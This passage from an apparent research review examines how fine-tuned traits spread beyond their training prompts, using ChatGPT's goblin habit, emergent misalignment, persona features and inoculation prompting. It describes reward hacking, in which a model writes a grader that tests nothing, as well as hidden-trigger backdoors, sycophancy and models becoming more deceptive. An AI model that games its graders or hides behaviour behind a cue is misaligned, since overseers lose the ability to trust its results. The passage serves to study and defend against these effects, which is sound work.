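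The post reports some small tests. Its author asked five GPT models ten times each, with no system prompt, what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 each mentioned goblins once, and the newer models, including GPT-5.5, never did. The author took such results as evidence that human feedback in training had not caused the habit, but conceded that this was wrong when OpenAI published its explanation.

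Ten answers are too few to detect a habit like this. If goblins appeared in 5% of answers, ten answers would contain none about 60% of the time. Much larger samples did show the habit. Arena, a site where people compare models, reported that creature words became more common across successive GPT models in its own traffic. Nerdy was a ChatGPT setting that Arena's users could not have selected, so this is independent evidence that the habit appeared without its training cue.

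Another forum post, *The goblins are the paperclips*, argues that people noticed this case only because the habit involved a single noun, which a text search can find. A reward could also change how confident a model sounds or how often it uses a tool, and few users would notice. The post speculates that such leaks are much more common than the noticed ones. That is plausible, but a single case found because it was easy to notice cannot show how common the others are.

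### Does distance from the default explain the case?

Zhao and colleagues used the opening sentence of the Nerdy prompt as their mentor prompt, and the goblin habit stayed mostly confined to that prompt. The 78-fold gap in ChatGPT fits their hypothesis that a trait stays confined when the prompted persona is far from the default assistant, but the habit's growth without the Nerdy prompt appears to contradict it.

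Part of the conflict comes from the choice of measure, since a trait that counts as confined in an experiment can still be a visible nuisance in a product. In the runs with goblin rates of 63.8% under the training prompts and 0.4% under others, the first rate was about 160 times the second, so the habit was even more concentrated than in ChatGPT. But 0.4% is one answer in 250, which would mean a great many answers mentioning goblins in a product as widely used as ChatGPT. It could also be a large proportional increase if the untrained model almost never mentioned them.

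The training also differed. Zhao and colleagues taught the habit to small models in one round of supervised examples, while OpenAI used reinforcement learning and several generations of models. GPT-5.1's default assistant was also more playful, which may have brought it closer to Nerdy. If so, the hypothesis would predict wider spread. Outsiders cannot check how close the two were, because that requires access to the model's activations.

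Another result from Zhao and colleagues suggests how the feedback loop could have undone the confinement. They trained the goblin habit first with no system prompt, then again under one of three other prompts. Goblins then appeared in 68.0% of answers outside the second round's training prompt, compared with 46.4% after the first round alone and 0.4% after the second round alone.

If ChatGPT's default assistant learned the habit from reused answers, later rewards under the Nerdy prompt could have spread it beyond that prompt much more than earlier rewards did. Direct transfer and reuse would then have strengthened each other. If so, mentions of goblins without the prompt should have grown more slowly, relative to mentions with it, in the first models OpenAI trained with the Nerdy reward than in later ones. OpenAI could check this by comparing the growth curves of successive models.

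## What internal activations show

Fine-tuning can change how a model processes ordinary text without visibly changing what it writes. Researchers look for such changes in the model's activations, the internal numbers that each layer produces as one vector per token.

They can take a difference by running the same text through the model before and after fine-tuning and subtracting one vector from the other. This shows what training changed, but not whether the change affects any answer. They can also add a chosen vector *v* to the activations while the model writes, which is called steering:

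steered activation = original activation + α × *v*

The number α sets the strength. If the answers change, the vector can cause that change. In patching, researchers replace the activations at certain positions in a text with those from another run, such as a run of the original model. If a trained behaviour then disappears, it depended on how training had changed the activations at those positions.

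### Traces of training on unrelated text

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examined 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and six showed emergent misalignment after training on bad advice. Another six had learned to give hints about a secret word in a game, and one had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers.

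The researchers ran 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text through each fine-tuned model and its original, and averaged the differences in middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. To read an average difference, they inserted it into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word, then recorded which tokens became most likely. At the most informative position, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning data, even though the web text was unrelated to that data.

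The researchers also steered each fine-tuned model with its own average activation difference. When they asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained on false baking facts wrote a heading about a cake-baking method. A model trained on risky financial advice recommended high-growth stocks.

Minder and colleagues then gave these results to an investigating agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model had learned. It could also send a limited number of prompts to the fine-tuned model and the original:

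| Information | Prompts allowed | Broad subject identified | Specific details identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation traces | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation traces | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent was more than twice as good at identifying the broad subject when it had the traces. Minder and colleagues report that it was over 30 times better at identifying the details, but that ratio is imprecise because the agent's success rate without the traces was only about 1%.

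The agent without traces usually missed the subject of the training, even though it could ask 50 questions. Learned content can therefore affect how a model processes almost any text while being hard to find in its answers, at least for someone who does not know what to ask about. But the traces reveal a subject much more reliably than a specific claim, so their effect is closer to priming than to using a fact. For a model trained on the false baking facts, the agent only had to name baking to get credit for finding the broad subject.

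Minder and colleagues suspect the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can predict all of them slightly better by representing baking all the time. To test this in three small models, they replaced only the part of each activation that lay along the trace with the original model's value. All three models then predicted their training documents less well. Two of them also predicted ordinary web text better, so the trace had been making their predictions of that text worse. In the third, the effect on web text was no larger than when they patched unrelated directions.

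Mixing web pages into the training data weakened the traces, even at one page for every ten synthetic documents. With as many web pages as synthetic documents, the agent's average grade never exceeded 2 out of 5. In one model, the web pages also clearly weakened belief in the planted facts. Slocum and colleagues had mixed in equal numbers of web pages to limit unwanted mentions of a planted subject, so those mentions and the traces may have the same cause.

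Ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace in the model's activations, presumably because its examples share no single subject. This method might therefore miss a habit that a model picks up during broad post-training, such as ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, ran models on unrelated web text before and after fine-tuning. They compared the scores that determine the next token and counted which tokens' scores rose most often. This gave a clearer signal than activation differences at every mixture they tried, up to two parts web text to one part fine-tuning data. In a model trained on false facts about baking and Python comments, the rising tokens included one group about baking, one about code and one of word fragments in capitals. The capitals matched the headings of the synthetic documents, a feature nobody had meant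 to teach.

As with priming, a token's score can rise without the token appearing in answers. Content can also be present without leaving a readable trace. In models with implanted biases, Kocher and colleagues found words related to only about a third of the biases. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, found that behaviours tied to a hidden trigger usually leave a trace on ordinary text, but do not have to.

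### A nearly constant vector

One explanation for such broad effects is that fine-tuning adds almost the same vector to the model's activations, whatever the input. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this in Gemma 3 12B, using tasks whose training data never states the fact or trait being tested. In one task, the model learned to choose the cautious option in invented scenarios and was then tested on whether it would describe itself as cautious. In another, it learned the distances between "City 12345" and other cities, and had to work out which real city "City 12345" was.

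Researchers trained a low-rank adapter on a single layer and recorded the vector it added to the activations at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly every pair of vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1, so the adapter moved the activations along almost the same line whatever the text.

The researchers extracted this direction and used it to steer the original model. Steering in early layers matched the adapter on a task of identifying a hidden mathematical function, though less consistently. Vectors they trained directly, without an adapter, did at least as well as adapters on every task except one with a hidden trigger.

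One suggestion is that the model already represents concepts such as caution, and that many of its later computations use those representations. Fine-tuning finds a vector that pushes the activations towards the concept, which changes everything that depends on it. In the model trained to be cautious, the tokens closest to the vector included "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages.

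If training adds the same vector at every token, the change does not depend on the prompt, so it is the same for the default assistant as for any persona. Such a vector could also explain why goblin mentions grew in parallel with and without the Nerdy prompt, if it raised the word's log odds by a similar amount in both settings.

Cue-dependent behaviour can fit this picture if the strength of the vector varies with the input. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes an adapter as a sum of terms, each of which has this form:

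added vector = (*c* · *h*) × *v*

Here *h* is the activation, *c* is a direction that the adapter detects and *v* is the direction it steers in. If *c* · *h* is about the same for every text, the result is a constant vector. If it is large only after one system prompt, the behaviour appears only after that prompt. Cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector, so the Trafalgar comparison is good evidence for a constant direction but weaker evidence for a constant strength.

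A vector can also act on only part of a text. In the city and function tasks, the directly trained vectors applied only to the tokens of the codename, so they would have had no effect on a prompt without it. The link between Pangolin and German might work similarly.

Even a constant vector can produce conditional behaviour. In the task with a hidden trigger, the model had to take risks only when the trigger was present. Adding the same vector at the last token before every answer made the model do this almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. The vector seems to have changed which earlier tokens the model drew on, because restoring the original model's values for that step removed the effect. However, neither the vector nor an adapter enabled the model to report that it had a trigger, so the task was not a successful case of out-of-context reasoning.

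All these results come from one model, and the main comparisons use the layer that worked best for each task. On the city and function tasks, adapters on all layers produced almost no out-of-context reasoning. Fine-tuning normally changes many layers at once, and a single vector may describe its effects poorly.

### System-prompt positions and the assistant header

Zhao and colleagues used patching to find where in a prompt a trained behaviour depends on the changes from training. A chat prompt begins with the system prompt and a marker that opens the user's turn. The user's message follows, and then the assistant header, a few tokens that open the reply and are the same in every prompt.

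Zhao and colleagues tested each fine-tuned model under its own training prompt. They replaced the activations in one layer at a time, at either the opening positions or the header, with those from the model before fine-tuning. These replacements had the largest effects in the middle layers.

In models whose goblin habit was confined to the training prompt, patching the opening positions greatly reduced goblin mentions, while patching the header did little. The opposite was true of the model trained under "You are a helpful assistant", whose habit had spread widely. For reward hacking, patching the header had more effect in most models, but patching the opening positions had more effect in models with narrower behaviour. Across the nine middle layers, narrower behaviour went with a larger role for the opening positions in both cases.

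This may explain why some behaviours appear in ordinary answers. Every conversation contains the header, so a change that takes effect there can influence answers even when there is no system prompt. If the change takes effect only at the system prompt's tokens, it has no effect without that prompt.

But the header comes after the system prompt and the user's message, so its activations already contain information about both. A behaviour could depend on the header and still appear only after a certain prompt. The simpler explanation that a distinctive prompt makes a good cue fits the results as well as the Persona Hierarchy Model does. Zhao and colleagues say only that the header may carry the influence of a shared default persona.

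### Persona features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for changes in activations that they could interpret as particular characters. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each activation vector into a small number of active features. Each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and people can often interpret it by reading the texts that activate it most.

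"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" compared the activations of about 2.1 million features in GPT-4o before and after training on bad advice. It then steered the original model with each of the 1,000 features whose activations had risen most, and identified the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine features were related to sarcasm.

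On this account, a model can predict bad advice about cars more easily when a character from pre-training who gives bad advice is active, so fine-tuning on that advice strengthens the character. The character's other behaviour then appears in answers on other topics. This directly supports the idea that fine-tuning changes a character, at least for emergent misalignment.

The toxic persona feature also became substantially more active in models trained on data with only 5% bad examples, although their misalignment score was still 0%. Models gave misaligned answers once 25% of the health advice, or 75% of the code, in their training data was bad. Each proportion was tested in a separate training run, so these results do not show that a model in which this feature is more active will later misbehave.

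A score of 0% can also mean that the test used the wrong questions. One model trained to cheat on coding problems scored 0% on the main test, even though its toxic persona feature was more active. Other tests showed that it had become more deceptive.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Training on bad advice strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation and attempts to bypass a model's restrictions. It weakened features for refusal and for the model's identity as an assistant. In three of the models, the researchers also steered with 50 features per model, chosen at random from those that had changed most, and this almost never caused coherent misalignment. The effect of steering therefore depends on which features they use, not just on disturbing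 the model.

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reported that many of the GPT-4o features whose activation had fallen most after fine-tuning were related to answering questions and giving advice. Strengthening the feature that had fallen furthest reduced misalignment to below 1% in all the misaligned models, without making their answers incoherent. Weakening features of this kind in the original model often did little to make it misaligned, so strengthening them seems to suppress misalignment more than weakening them causes it.

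In conversations, this "assistant persona" feature is most active on the last token of the header, the marker that opens every assistant reply. Zhao and colleagues used different models and a different method, and found that broad behaviours depend on the same part of the prompt. The two results together are better evidence than either alone that the header carries part of the default assistant persona. OpenAI speculates that adopting any other persona involves suppressing the default one, but its experiments cover only misaligned personas.

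### A map of the default persona

The Assistant Axis gives a broader picture of where the default assistant lies among other characters. Lu and colleagues averaged the activations of three models over their replies as each of 275 roles, then looked for the directions along which the roles differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters, such as a bard or a ghost, to roles such as evaluator and consultant. The default assistant was almost at the consultant's end. The axis itself is the difference between two averages:

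Assistant Axis = average activation of the default assistant − average activation of the other roles

Steering away from the assistant end made models more likely to lose their identity as an AI. Without steering, Qwen3-32B still gave its name as Qwen when a system prompt cast it as a debugger. With steering, it called itself Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Steering towards the assistant end reduced harmful replies to prompts that tried to make the model misbehave by giving it a persona.

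A model can also move along this axis with no system prompt. In simulated conversations, models stayed near the assistant end when the topic was coding or writing, but drifted away when the user was in emotional distress or wanted to discuss the nature of AI. The latest user message predicted a model's position, accounting for 53% to 77% of the variation.

The default assistant therefore covers a range of behaviour, and ordinary answers come from different parts of that range. A trait confined to a distant persona might reappear in a conversation that drifts towards that persona, even if the cue from training never returns. This would fit the anecdotes about goblins in playful chats, but Lu and colleagues did not study traits learned in fine-tuning.

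Position on the axis is also a poor predictor of which traits will appear. Angels and demons lie at a similar distance from the default assistant, but models playing demons gave more harmful answers. A training prompt's distance from the default might help predict whether a trait will spread, but two prompts at the same distance could lead to very different characters.

### Truth probes during role-play

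Traces and features can reveal learned content that is missing from a model's answers. A model can also fluently state something that its activations still represent as false. Sturgeon and colleagues studied this with 15 personas from the past, including Darwin. For each persona, they wrote 120 false statements that the character would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, and 120 false statements on matching topics that the character would have rejected.

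They scored the statements with a truth probe on a scale where 0 is the average for known falsehoods and 1 is the average for known truths. They also challenged the models' false claims and tested whether the models would reason from them. The results for Llama 3.3 70B were as follows:

| Training | Shift towards "true" | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of the character's answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
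| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad advice causing emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After training on a character's answers, models identified as that character 98% of the time, yet the probe score for the character's false beliefs hardly changed. When challenged, the models often withdrew a claim while staying in character. Anyone judging by their answers alone would greatly overestimate how much they had come to treat as true.

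Open Character Training had a deeper effect. Emergent misalignment produced the largest shift, 0.28, although that training taught no historical facts. This figure is for statements that deny atrocities or praise those responsible, so it is not exactly comparable with the result for Darwin's beliefs. Still, the difference remained when the researchers trained characters and misaligned models with the same method and amount of data.

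Sturgeon and colleagues used probes to measure how deeply the fine-tuned characters held their beliefs. They tested each character under its own system prompt, so the scores do not show whether the default assistant had taken on any of those beliefs.

A change in a truth score also doesn't always mean a lasting change in belief. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), two copies of a model role-played an argument about whether they were conscious. The model's internal representation of what was factual flipped back and forth depending on which side it was playing. The paper attributes this to role-play rather than any deeper change in the model's knowledge. Truth probes may also respond to how plausible or coherent a statement is, which is one reason Sturgeon and colleagues combined them with challenges.

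### From a trace to a rate

None of these measurements gives the share of users who will see the learned content. The same internal change can have very different effects depending on what the model was already likely to write. Suppose that training adds 3 to the log odds of an invented word in every setting, which multiplies the odds by about 20:

| Setting | Probability before | Probability after |
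|---|---|---|
| A playful story | 10% | 69% |
| A question about tax | 0.0001% | 0.002% |

The word would appear in most of the stories and almost never in the tax answers, even though the internal change is the same in both. To predict how often it would appear in a product, a developer would also need to know how often users ask for each kind of answer.

The size of an internal change does not reliably predict its effect on behavior. Vetter and colleagues found no correlation between how much fine-tuning had increased a feature's activation and how strongly that feature could cause misalignment.

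Another problem with steering is that researchers choose its strength. OpenAI's researchers and Vetter and colleagues both used the strongest effect they could get while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with one feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, but the highest rate after fine-tuning was 35%. The steering figure measures what the feature can cause, not what training did to the model's answers. Even the 35% comes from eight questions that researchers chose because they tend to reveal misalignment, so the rate in everyday use could be far lower.

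Activations may be most useful for deciding what to count, especially for traits that, unlike mentions of goblins, a text search cannot find. If the activation of a manipulation feature rises, for example, researchers could look for manipulation in a large sample of real conversations and measure how often it occurs there.

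## Training changes that confine or widen the spread

Correlations and activation traces can suggest why a trait spreads, but changing one part of training and measuring the spread again gives more direct evidence. Zhao and colleagues found that, in their grid of 120 models, traits spread further when the training prompt was close to the default assistant. They therefore tried to stop training from changing the default assistant, to see whether this would confine the trait.

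### Holding the default assistant in place

Their method, persona-preserving regularization, adds a penalty to ordinary fine-tuning. The model learns the new behaviour under its training prompt, but pays a cost if its answers with no system prompt move away from the original model's:

loss = task loss under the training prompt + average over questions of D(original ‖ new)

"Original" and "new" are the probabilities of possible answers, with no system prompt, before and during training. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

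D(P ‖ Q) = sum over answers of P(answer) × log [ P(answer) ÷ Q(answer) ]

As a simplified example, suppose the penalty depends only on whether an answer mentions goblins, and the original model mentions them 0.1% of the time. If the new model mentions them 40% of the time, the penalty is about 0.50. At 1%, the penalty is only 0.007.

Zhao and colleagues tested the penalty on models trained under "You are a helpful assistant", a prompt from which behaviours normally spread widely:

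| Model and behaviour | Training prompt, no penalty | Other prompts, no penalty | Training prompt, with penalty | Other prompts, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, goblins | 56.0% | 39.4% | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, goblins | 60.1% | 50.5% | 64.0% | 6.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, reward hacking | 69.0% | 69.5% | 74.2% | 10.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward hacking | 87.9% | 87.1% | 86.7% | 24.5% |

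The penalty applied only to answers with no system prompt, yet the behaviour also became much rarer when the model was prompted to play characters such as a noir detective or a counsellor. The Persona Hierarchy Model predicts this because, in that theory, the default assistant influences all other characters.

In a second version of the method, the researchers sampled the original model's answers with no system prompt and mixed them into the training data. This worked about as well, reducing goblin mentions under other prompts to 4.0% in Qwen3-4B. Because the system prompt distinguishes the examples with the habit from those without it, a simpler explanation may be that the model learned to treat "You are a helpful assistant" as the cue, as GPT-4o did with fish in the recipe experiment.

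Zhao and colleagues always used the default assistant as the reference. Applying the penalty under an unusual character's prompt instead would help separate the two explanations. This should confine the habit about as well if contrast is all that matters, but less well if the default assistant has a special role.

The prompt that the behaviour is confined to also matters to developers. "You are a helpful assistant" is very common, so a model that mentions goblins 61.0% of the time under that prompt would still annoy many users.

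### Preventing a behaviour in reinforcement learning

Zhao and colleagues also used the penalty in their reinforcement learning experiment, in which Qwen3-4B learned to cheat on programming problems. Each problem named the function that would test the solution, and the model could write its own version of that function. A version that tested nothing earned the same maximum reward as a correct solution.

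Here they reversed the order of the models in the penalty to D(new ‖ original), which averages over the new model's answers. In the goblin example, this raises the penalty for a 40% rate from 0.50 to about 2.1. The reversed penalty is therefore larger than the original one when the new model starts doing something the original model almost never did, such as exploiting a grader.

They compared this with a standard penalty that keeps the model close to the original under the training prompt itself, and with inoculation prompting, which trains the model under a prompt that explicitly permits the cheating:

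| Training | Cheating under the programmer prompt | Cheating with no system prompt | Cheating under a prompt forbidding it | Correct solutions, average over four prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 39.5% |
| No penalty | 49.8% | 41.8% | 53.6% | 44.0% |
| Standard penalty | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 40.3% |
| Inoculation prompting | 42.7% | 23.3% | 39.1% | 39.1% |
| Persona-preserving penalty | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 44.2% |

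Both penalties stopped the cheating, but only the persona-preserving one kept the improvement in correct solutions. The standard penalty seems to have worked mainly by preventing the model from learning much. The strength of the persona-preserving penalty had little effect on cheating. Even at a fifth of the normal strength, the cheating rate was at most 0.7%, except under a prompt that encouraged cheating, where it was 7.6%. Stronger penalties mainly reduced accuracy.

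This result differs from the goblin result because the cheating also disappeared under the training prompt. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty made the model less likely to try the exploit, which gave reinforcement learning fewer chances to reward it. In the goblin experiment, every example demonstrated the habit, so the model was bound to learn it. The reinforcement learning result is good evidence that the penalty can prevent a behaviour, but it doesn't show where an established behaviour would appear.

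### Earlier training that widens the spread

If changes to the default assistant make a trait spread, then training the default assistant first should make later learning spread further. Zhao and colleagues tested this in their two-stage goblin experiment, and ran the same test with other behaviours and with a different behaviour in each stage.

For the goblin habit, narrowness after the second stage fell from 63.5 points without the first stage to 4.8 when both stages taught the habit. For reward hacking, it fell from 51.0 to 5.8.

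Much of this fall in narrowness comes from the first stage, which had already taught the habit to the default assistant. After both stages, the model mentioned goblins in 72.8% of answers under the second training prompt. If the second stage had affected only that prompt, the average rate under other prompts would have stayed at its first-stage level of 46.4%, and narrowness would have been 26.4 points. The rest of the fall, from 26.4 to 4.8 points, comes from second-stage learning that spread to other prompts.

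Using a different behaviour in each training stage avoids this problem. After a first stage of goblin training, narrowness for sycophancy fell from 20.7 to 7.4 points, although the goblin examples were unrelated to agreeing with users. The goblin training had also moved the second-stage prompts closer to the default assistant in the model's activations. The size of the effect varied between pairs of behaviours.

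When researchers aligned a character's prompt with the default assistant, as in the playful mentor experiment, later learning spread further in all nine combinations of prompt and behaviour they tried. For a competitive character, the narrowness of reward hacking fell from 34.6 to 2.0 points.

As a control, the researchers trained one unrelated character to answer like another, then taught the model each behaviour under the playful mentor's prompt. The mentor's distance from the default hardly changed, but narrowness still fell by 9.1 points for sycophancy and rose by 7.5 for reward hacking, so a difference of a few points is weak evidence of an effect. Aligning the mentor with the default reduced narrowness by more than 18 points for both behaviours, so that effect is probably real.

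Companies usually post-train a model in several stages, and a prompt that confines a habit in a fresh model may not confine it after an earlier stage has changed the default assistant.

### Inoculation prompting

A developer who knows which trait to avoid can try inoculation prompting. This method adds an instruction asking for that trait to the training examples, then omits the instruction when the model is in use. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every example had the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, often still in capitals. When the prompt asked for capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish without them.

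The method also worked on emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the misaligned answers that models later gave. This was true for datasets of insecure code, reward hacking, and harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. The models learned the narrow behaviour in each dataset, such as writing insecure code, and still showed it when the prompt was removed.

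Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the trait less surprising, so that training has less reason to change the model in general. For a trait that is either present or absent, the standard training loss gives:

push on the trait's log odds from one example = 1 − P(trait)

If a model would respond in Spanish 1% of the time, each Spanish training example pushes it toward Spanish with a strength of 0.99. If the prompt has already raised that probability to 90%, the strength is only 0.10.

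On this account, the prompt has to describe the trait, and Tan and colleagues found this to be the case. A prompt about a model that writes code with subtle errors reduced emergent misalignment, but a very similar prompt that did not mention errors did not.

The model can also learn what a prompt means from earlier fine-tuning. Tan and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-7B to speak Spanish under the prompt "You are Bob". That prompt then limited the spread of Spanish about as well as a direct instruction did. The same approach worked less well for capital letters with the prompt "You are Alice".

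In a parallel study, Anthropic notes that the method requires the developer to know the unwanted behaviour in advance, and that it sometimes made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. More passes through the training data weakened the method's effect in some cases.

Reducing a trait does not necessarily produce the right behaviour in its place. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* used questions about greatest common divisors, where an honest answer has to reject the user's mistake and give the correct number. Inoculation rarely produced such an answer.

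In Zhao and colleagues' October 2026 comparison, shown in the table above, inoculation reduced cheating with no system prompt from 41.8% to 23.3%, but the results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 17.4 points. Inoculation also eliminated the improvement in correct solutions, probably because a model that follows a prompt to exploit the grader gets full reward without solving the problem.

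This seems to conflict with a result that Dubiński and colleagues discuss, in which inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's production reinforcement learning. But Anthropic measured the broad misalignment that follows from learning to cheat, while Zhao and colleagues measured the cheating itself. A model could keep cheating and still avoid the broader effects, just as Tan and colleagues' models kept writing insecure code.

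### When the training prompt becomes the cue

A more basic objection is that the instruction may not need to describe the trait. If every training example has the same prompt, the model may learn to show the trait only when that prompt is present. A test without the prompt would then miss a trait the model still has.

Riché and Warncke, who had both worked on the original study with Tan, examined this in seven experimental set-ups in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026). In one set-up, they taught a model two traits at once, such as answering in French and being playful. Training with a fixed prompt unrelated to either trait partly or fully suppressed some traits once the researchers removed the prompt. The inoculation prompt for playfulness also suppressed the French, which they had wanted to keep.

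The researchers then replaced the single inoculation prompt with thousands of rewordings, which made it a weaker cue. The wanted traits mostly returned, but in most set-ups so did some of the unwanted ones. This suggests that part of the original benefit came from using a fixed prompt. The effect was not universal, since irrelevant prompts suppressed neither trait in the Spanish and capitals experiment. Each result comes from a single training run.

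Dubiński and colleagues found that the cue can be much broader than the training prompt. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with ordinary examples, all under the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time when a question had the formatting used for the biographical answers. With no system prompt, seven of ten inoculated models did so at most 1% of the time. But when the researchers restored the inoculation prompt, the rate was nearly 100%.

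The persona also returned under similar prompts, such as "When roleplaying, be funny!", and even under an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters. The rates varied greatly between models. With a different inoculation prompt, the persona returned only under prompts very close to that one.

Models trained on insecure code under the "malicious, evil" prompt similarly gave misaligned answers when a system prompt called them honest or truth-seeking. The honest and truth-seeking prompts did not cause misalignment in the original model, so the effect came from training. A developer might well use such a prompt in a product, but would have missed the effect by testing only without a system prompt.

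Other ways of cleaning up a model can have the same weakness. After training GPT-4o on insecure code, Dubiński and colleagues trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless answers. Misaligned answers almost disappeared in standard tests. When the prompt asked for code-like formatting, the rate of misaligned answers was about ten times higher, though still only 0.41%. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found more generally that adding clean data to bad data can leave an unwanted behaviour that appears only when a cue is present.

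### How far the objection goes

Riché and Warncke think that when inoculation works well, it acts mainly on the unwanted trait, and that the effect of a fixed prompt adds to this. They do not conclude that inoculation works only through cues.

Tan and colleagues' results support this view. The placebo prompt worked less well than the real one, and the model still wrote insecure code without the prompt. Neither result would be expected if a fixed prompt simply hid everything the model learned under it. However, a change of prompt might weaken the broad misalignment more easily than the insecure code, because the code was the training task and the misalignment was only a side effect.

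*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three models with 6.9 billion parameters, and that prompts naming the trait worked better than placebo prompts. Some of the protection remained even when the test included the inoculation prompt, whereas a prompt that acted only as a cue should have brought the behaviour back in full.

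But a random prompt can sometimes confine bad behaviour. Replying to a forum post by Mallen, another researcher described an experiment by Alex Cloud in which a model learned to misbehave only when a certain prompt was present. A random string worked about as well as a meaningful prompt. With the prompt, the model was more misaligned than one trained on the same bad data without any prompt. The researcher called this "fake" inoculation. Tan and colleagues found that a meaningless string did not work in their insecure-code experiment, where every example had the same prompt. If Cloud's training data also included good behaviour without the string, as the description suggests, that could explain why the results differed.

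The source of the training answers also matters. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers under the inoculation prompt. Mallen argues that if the model cheats, the prompt is probably the reason, so rewarding the cheating is likely to strengthen its link to the prompt. In supervised training, the answers often come from elsewhere, and the prompt may not fully explain them.

Dubiński and colleagues tested a version of this idea by training GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions. With the inoculation prompt present, the model gave misaligned answers to other questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. Under similar and opposite prompts, the model trained on its own answers gave no misaligned ones. However, the benefit did not appear in Qwen3-32B.

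Including written reasoning in the training data helped too. In DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment under the inoculation prompt was 18.4% in an earlier run without reasoning and 3.1% in a run with it. The reasoning often includes an explanation that the user wants a wrong answer, which may work like a longer inoculation prompt. But misalignment also fell to 6.3% in a version that kept the reasoning markers and left them empty, so the content of the reasoning accounts for only part of the difference. Dubiński and colleagues think these two factors help explain why inoculation worked well in Anthropic's training.

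Several newer methods try to make the cue less broad:

- *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds the inoculation prompt only to examples that contain the unwanted trait. Clean examples get a variety of other prompts, including neutral ones, unrelated statements and direct negations of the inoculation prompt. This should teach the model that a similar or opposite prompt is not the cue.
- *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the prompt with an adapter, and reports fewer surprising backdoors.
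- *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses an invented word as the inoculation cue. After fine-tuning on risky advice, all the test prompts built around this word increased misalignment. Negating the prompt or using an English synonym often failed to prevent it, although results varied widely between runs.

A developer who uses inoculation should therefore test the model with no prompt, the original prompt, similar prompts and opposite ones, though these tests can't rule out a cue that nobody thought to try.

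### Training only the later layers

Another approach restricts which weights training can change. Mukherjee and colleagues trained three consecutive layers of a model at a time. They measured the slope relating the rate of unsafe advice on a new topic to the rate on the training topic. In all ten pairs of topics, the slope was lower when the last three layers were trained than when the first three were. Between medical advice and home repair, for example, it was 0.37 for the last three layers and 0.63 for the first three.

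Using the same illustrative intercept of −0.5 for both slopes, these would give the following rates of unsafe advice on the new topic:

| Rate on training topic | New topic, first three layers | New topic, last three layers |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 13% | 19% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 98% | 79% | 60% |

In this example, a lower slope reduces the spread only once the model has learned the trait well, and Mukherjee and colleagues limit their conclusion in the same way. A developer who wants to teach a model something thoroughly on one topic could therefore benefit, but much of the unsafe behaviour could still spread.

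More familiar ways of limiting training had little effect on the slope. In Qwen2.5-14B, adjusting the adapter's rank or the strength of weight decay, which discourages large weights, changed the slope by at most 0.13. Training only the last three layers reduced it by a median of 0.28 compared with training the whole model.

The choice of layers made no difference to how far sycophancy spread, so this cannot be a general way to confine a trait.

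The researchers do not know why training later layers reduces the spread of unsafe advice. One possibility is that earlier layers hold more general features, so changing them affects more topics. But when the researchers steered the model's activations instead of training it, the slope did not fall steadily with depth. Steering the middle layers produced the most unsafe advice, so the layers where steering best triggers a behaviour are not necessarily those where training spreads it most. The experiments varied only the topic, so they do not show whether training later layers would confine a trait to one system prompt.

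### Keeping a new fact out of unrelated answers

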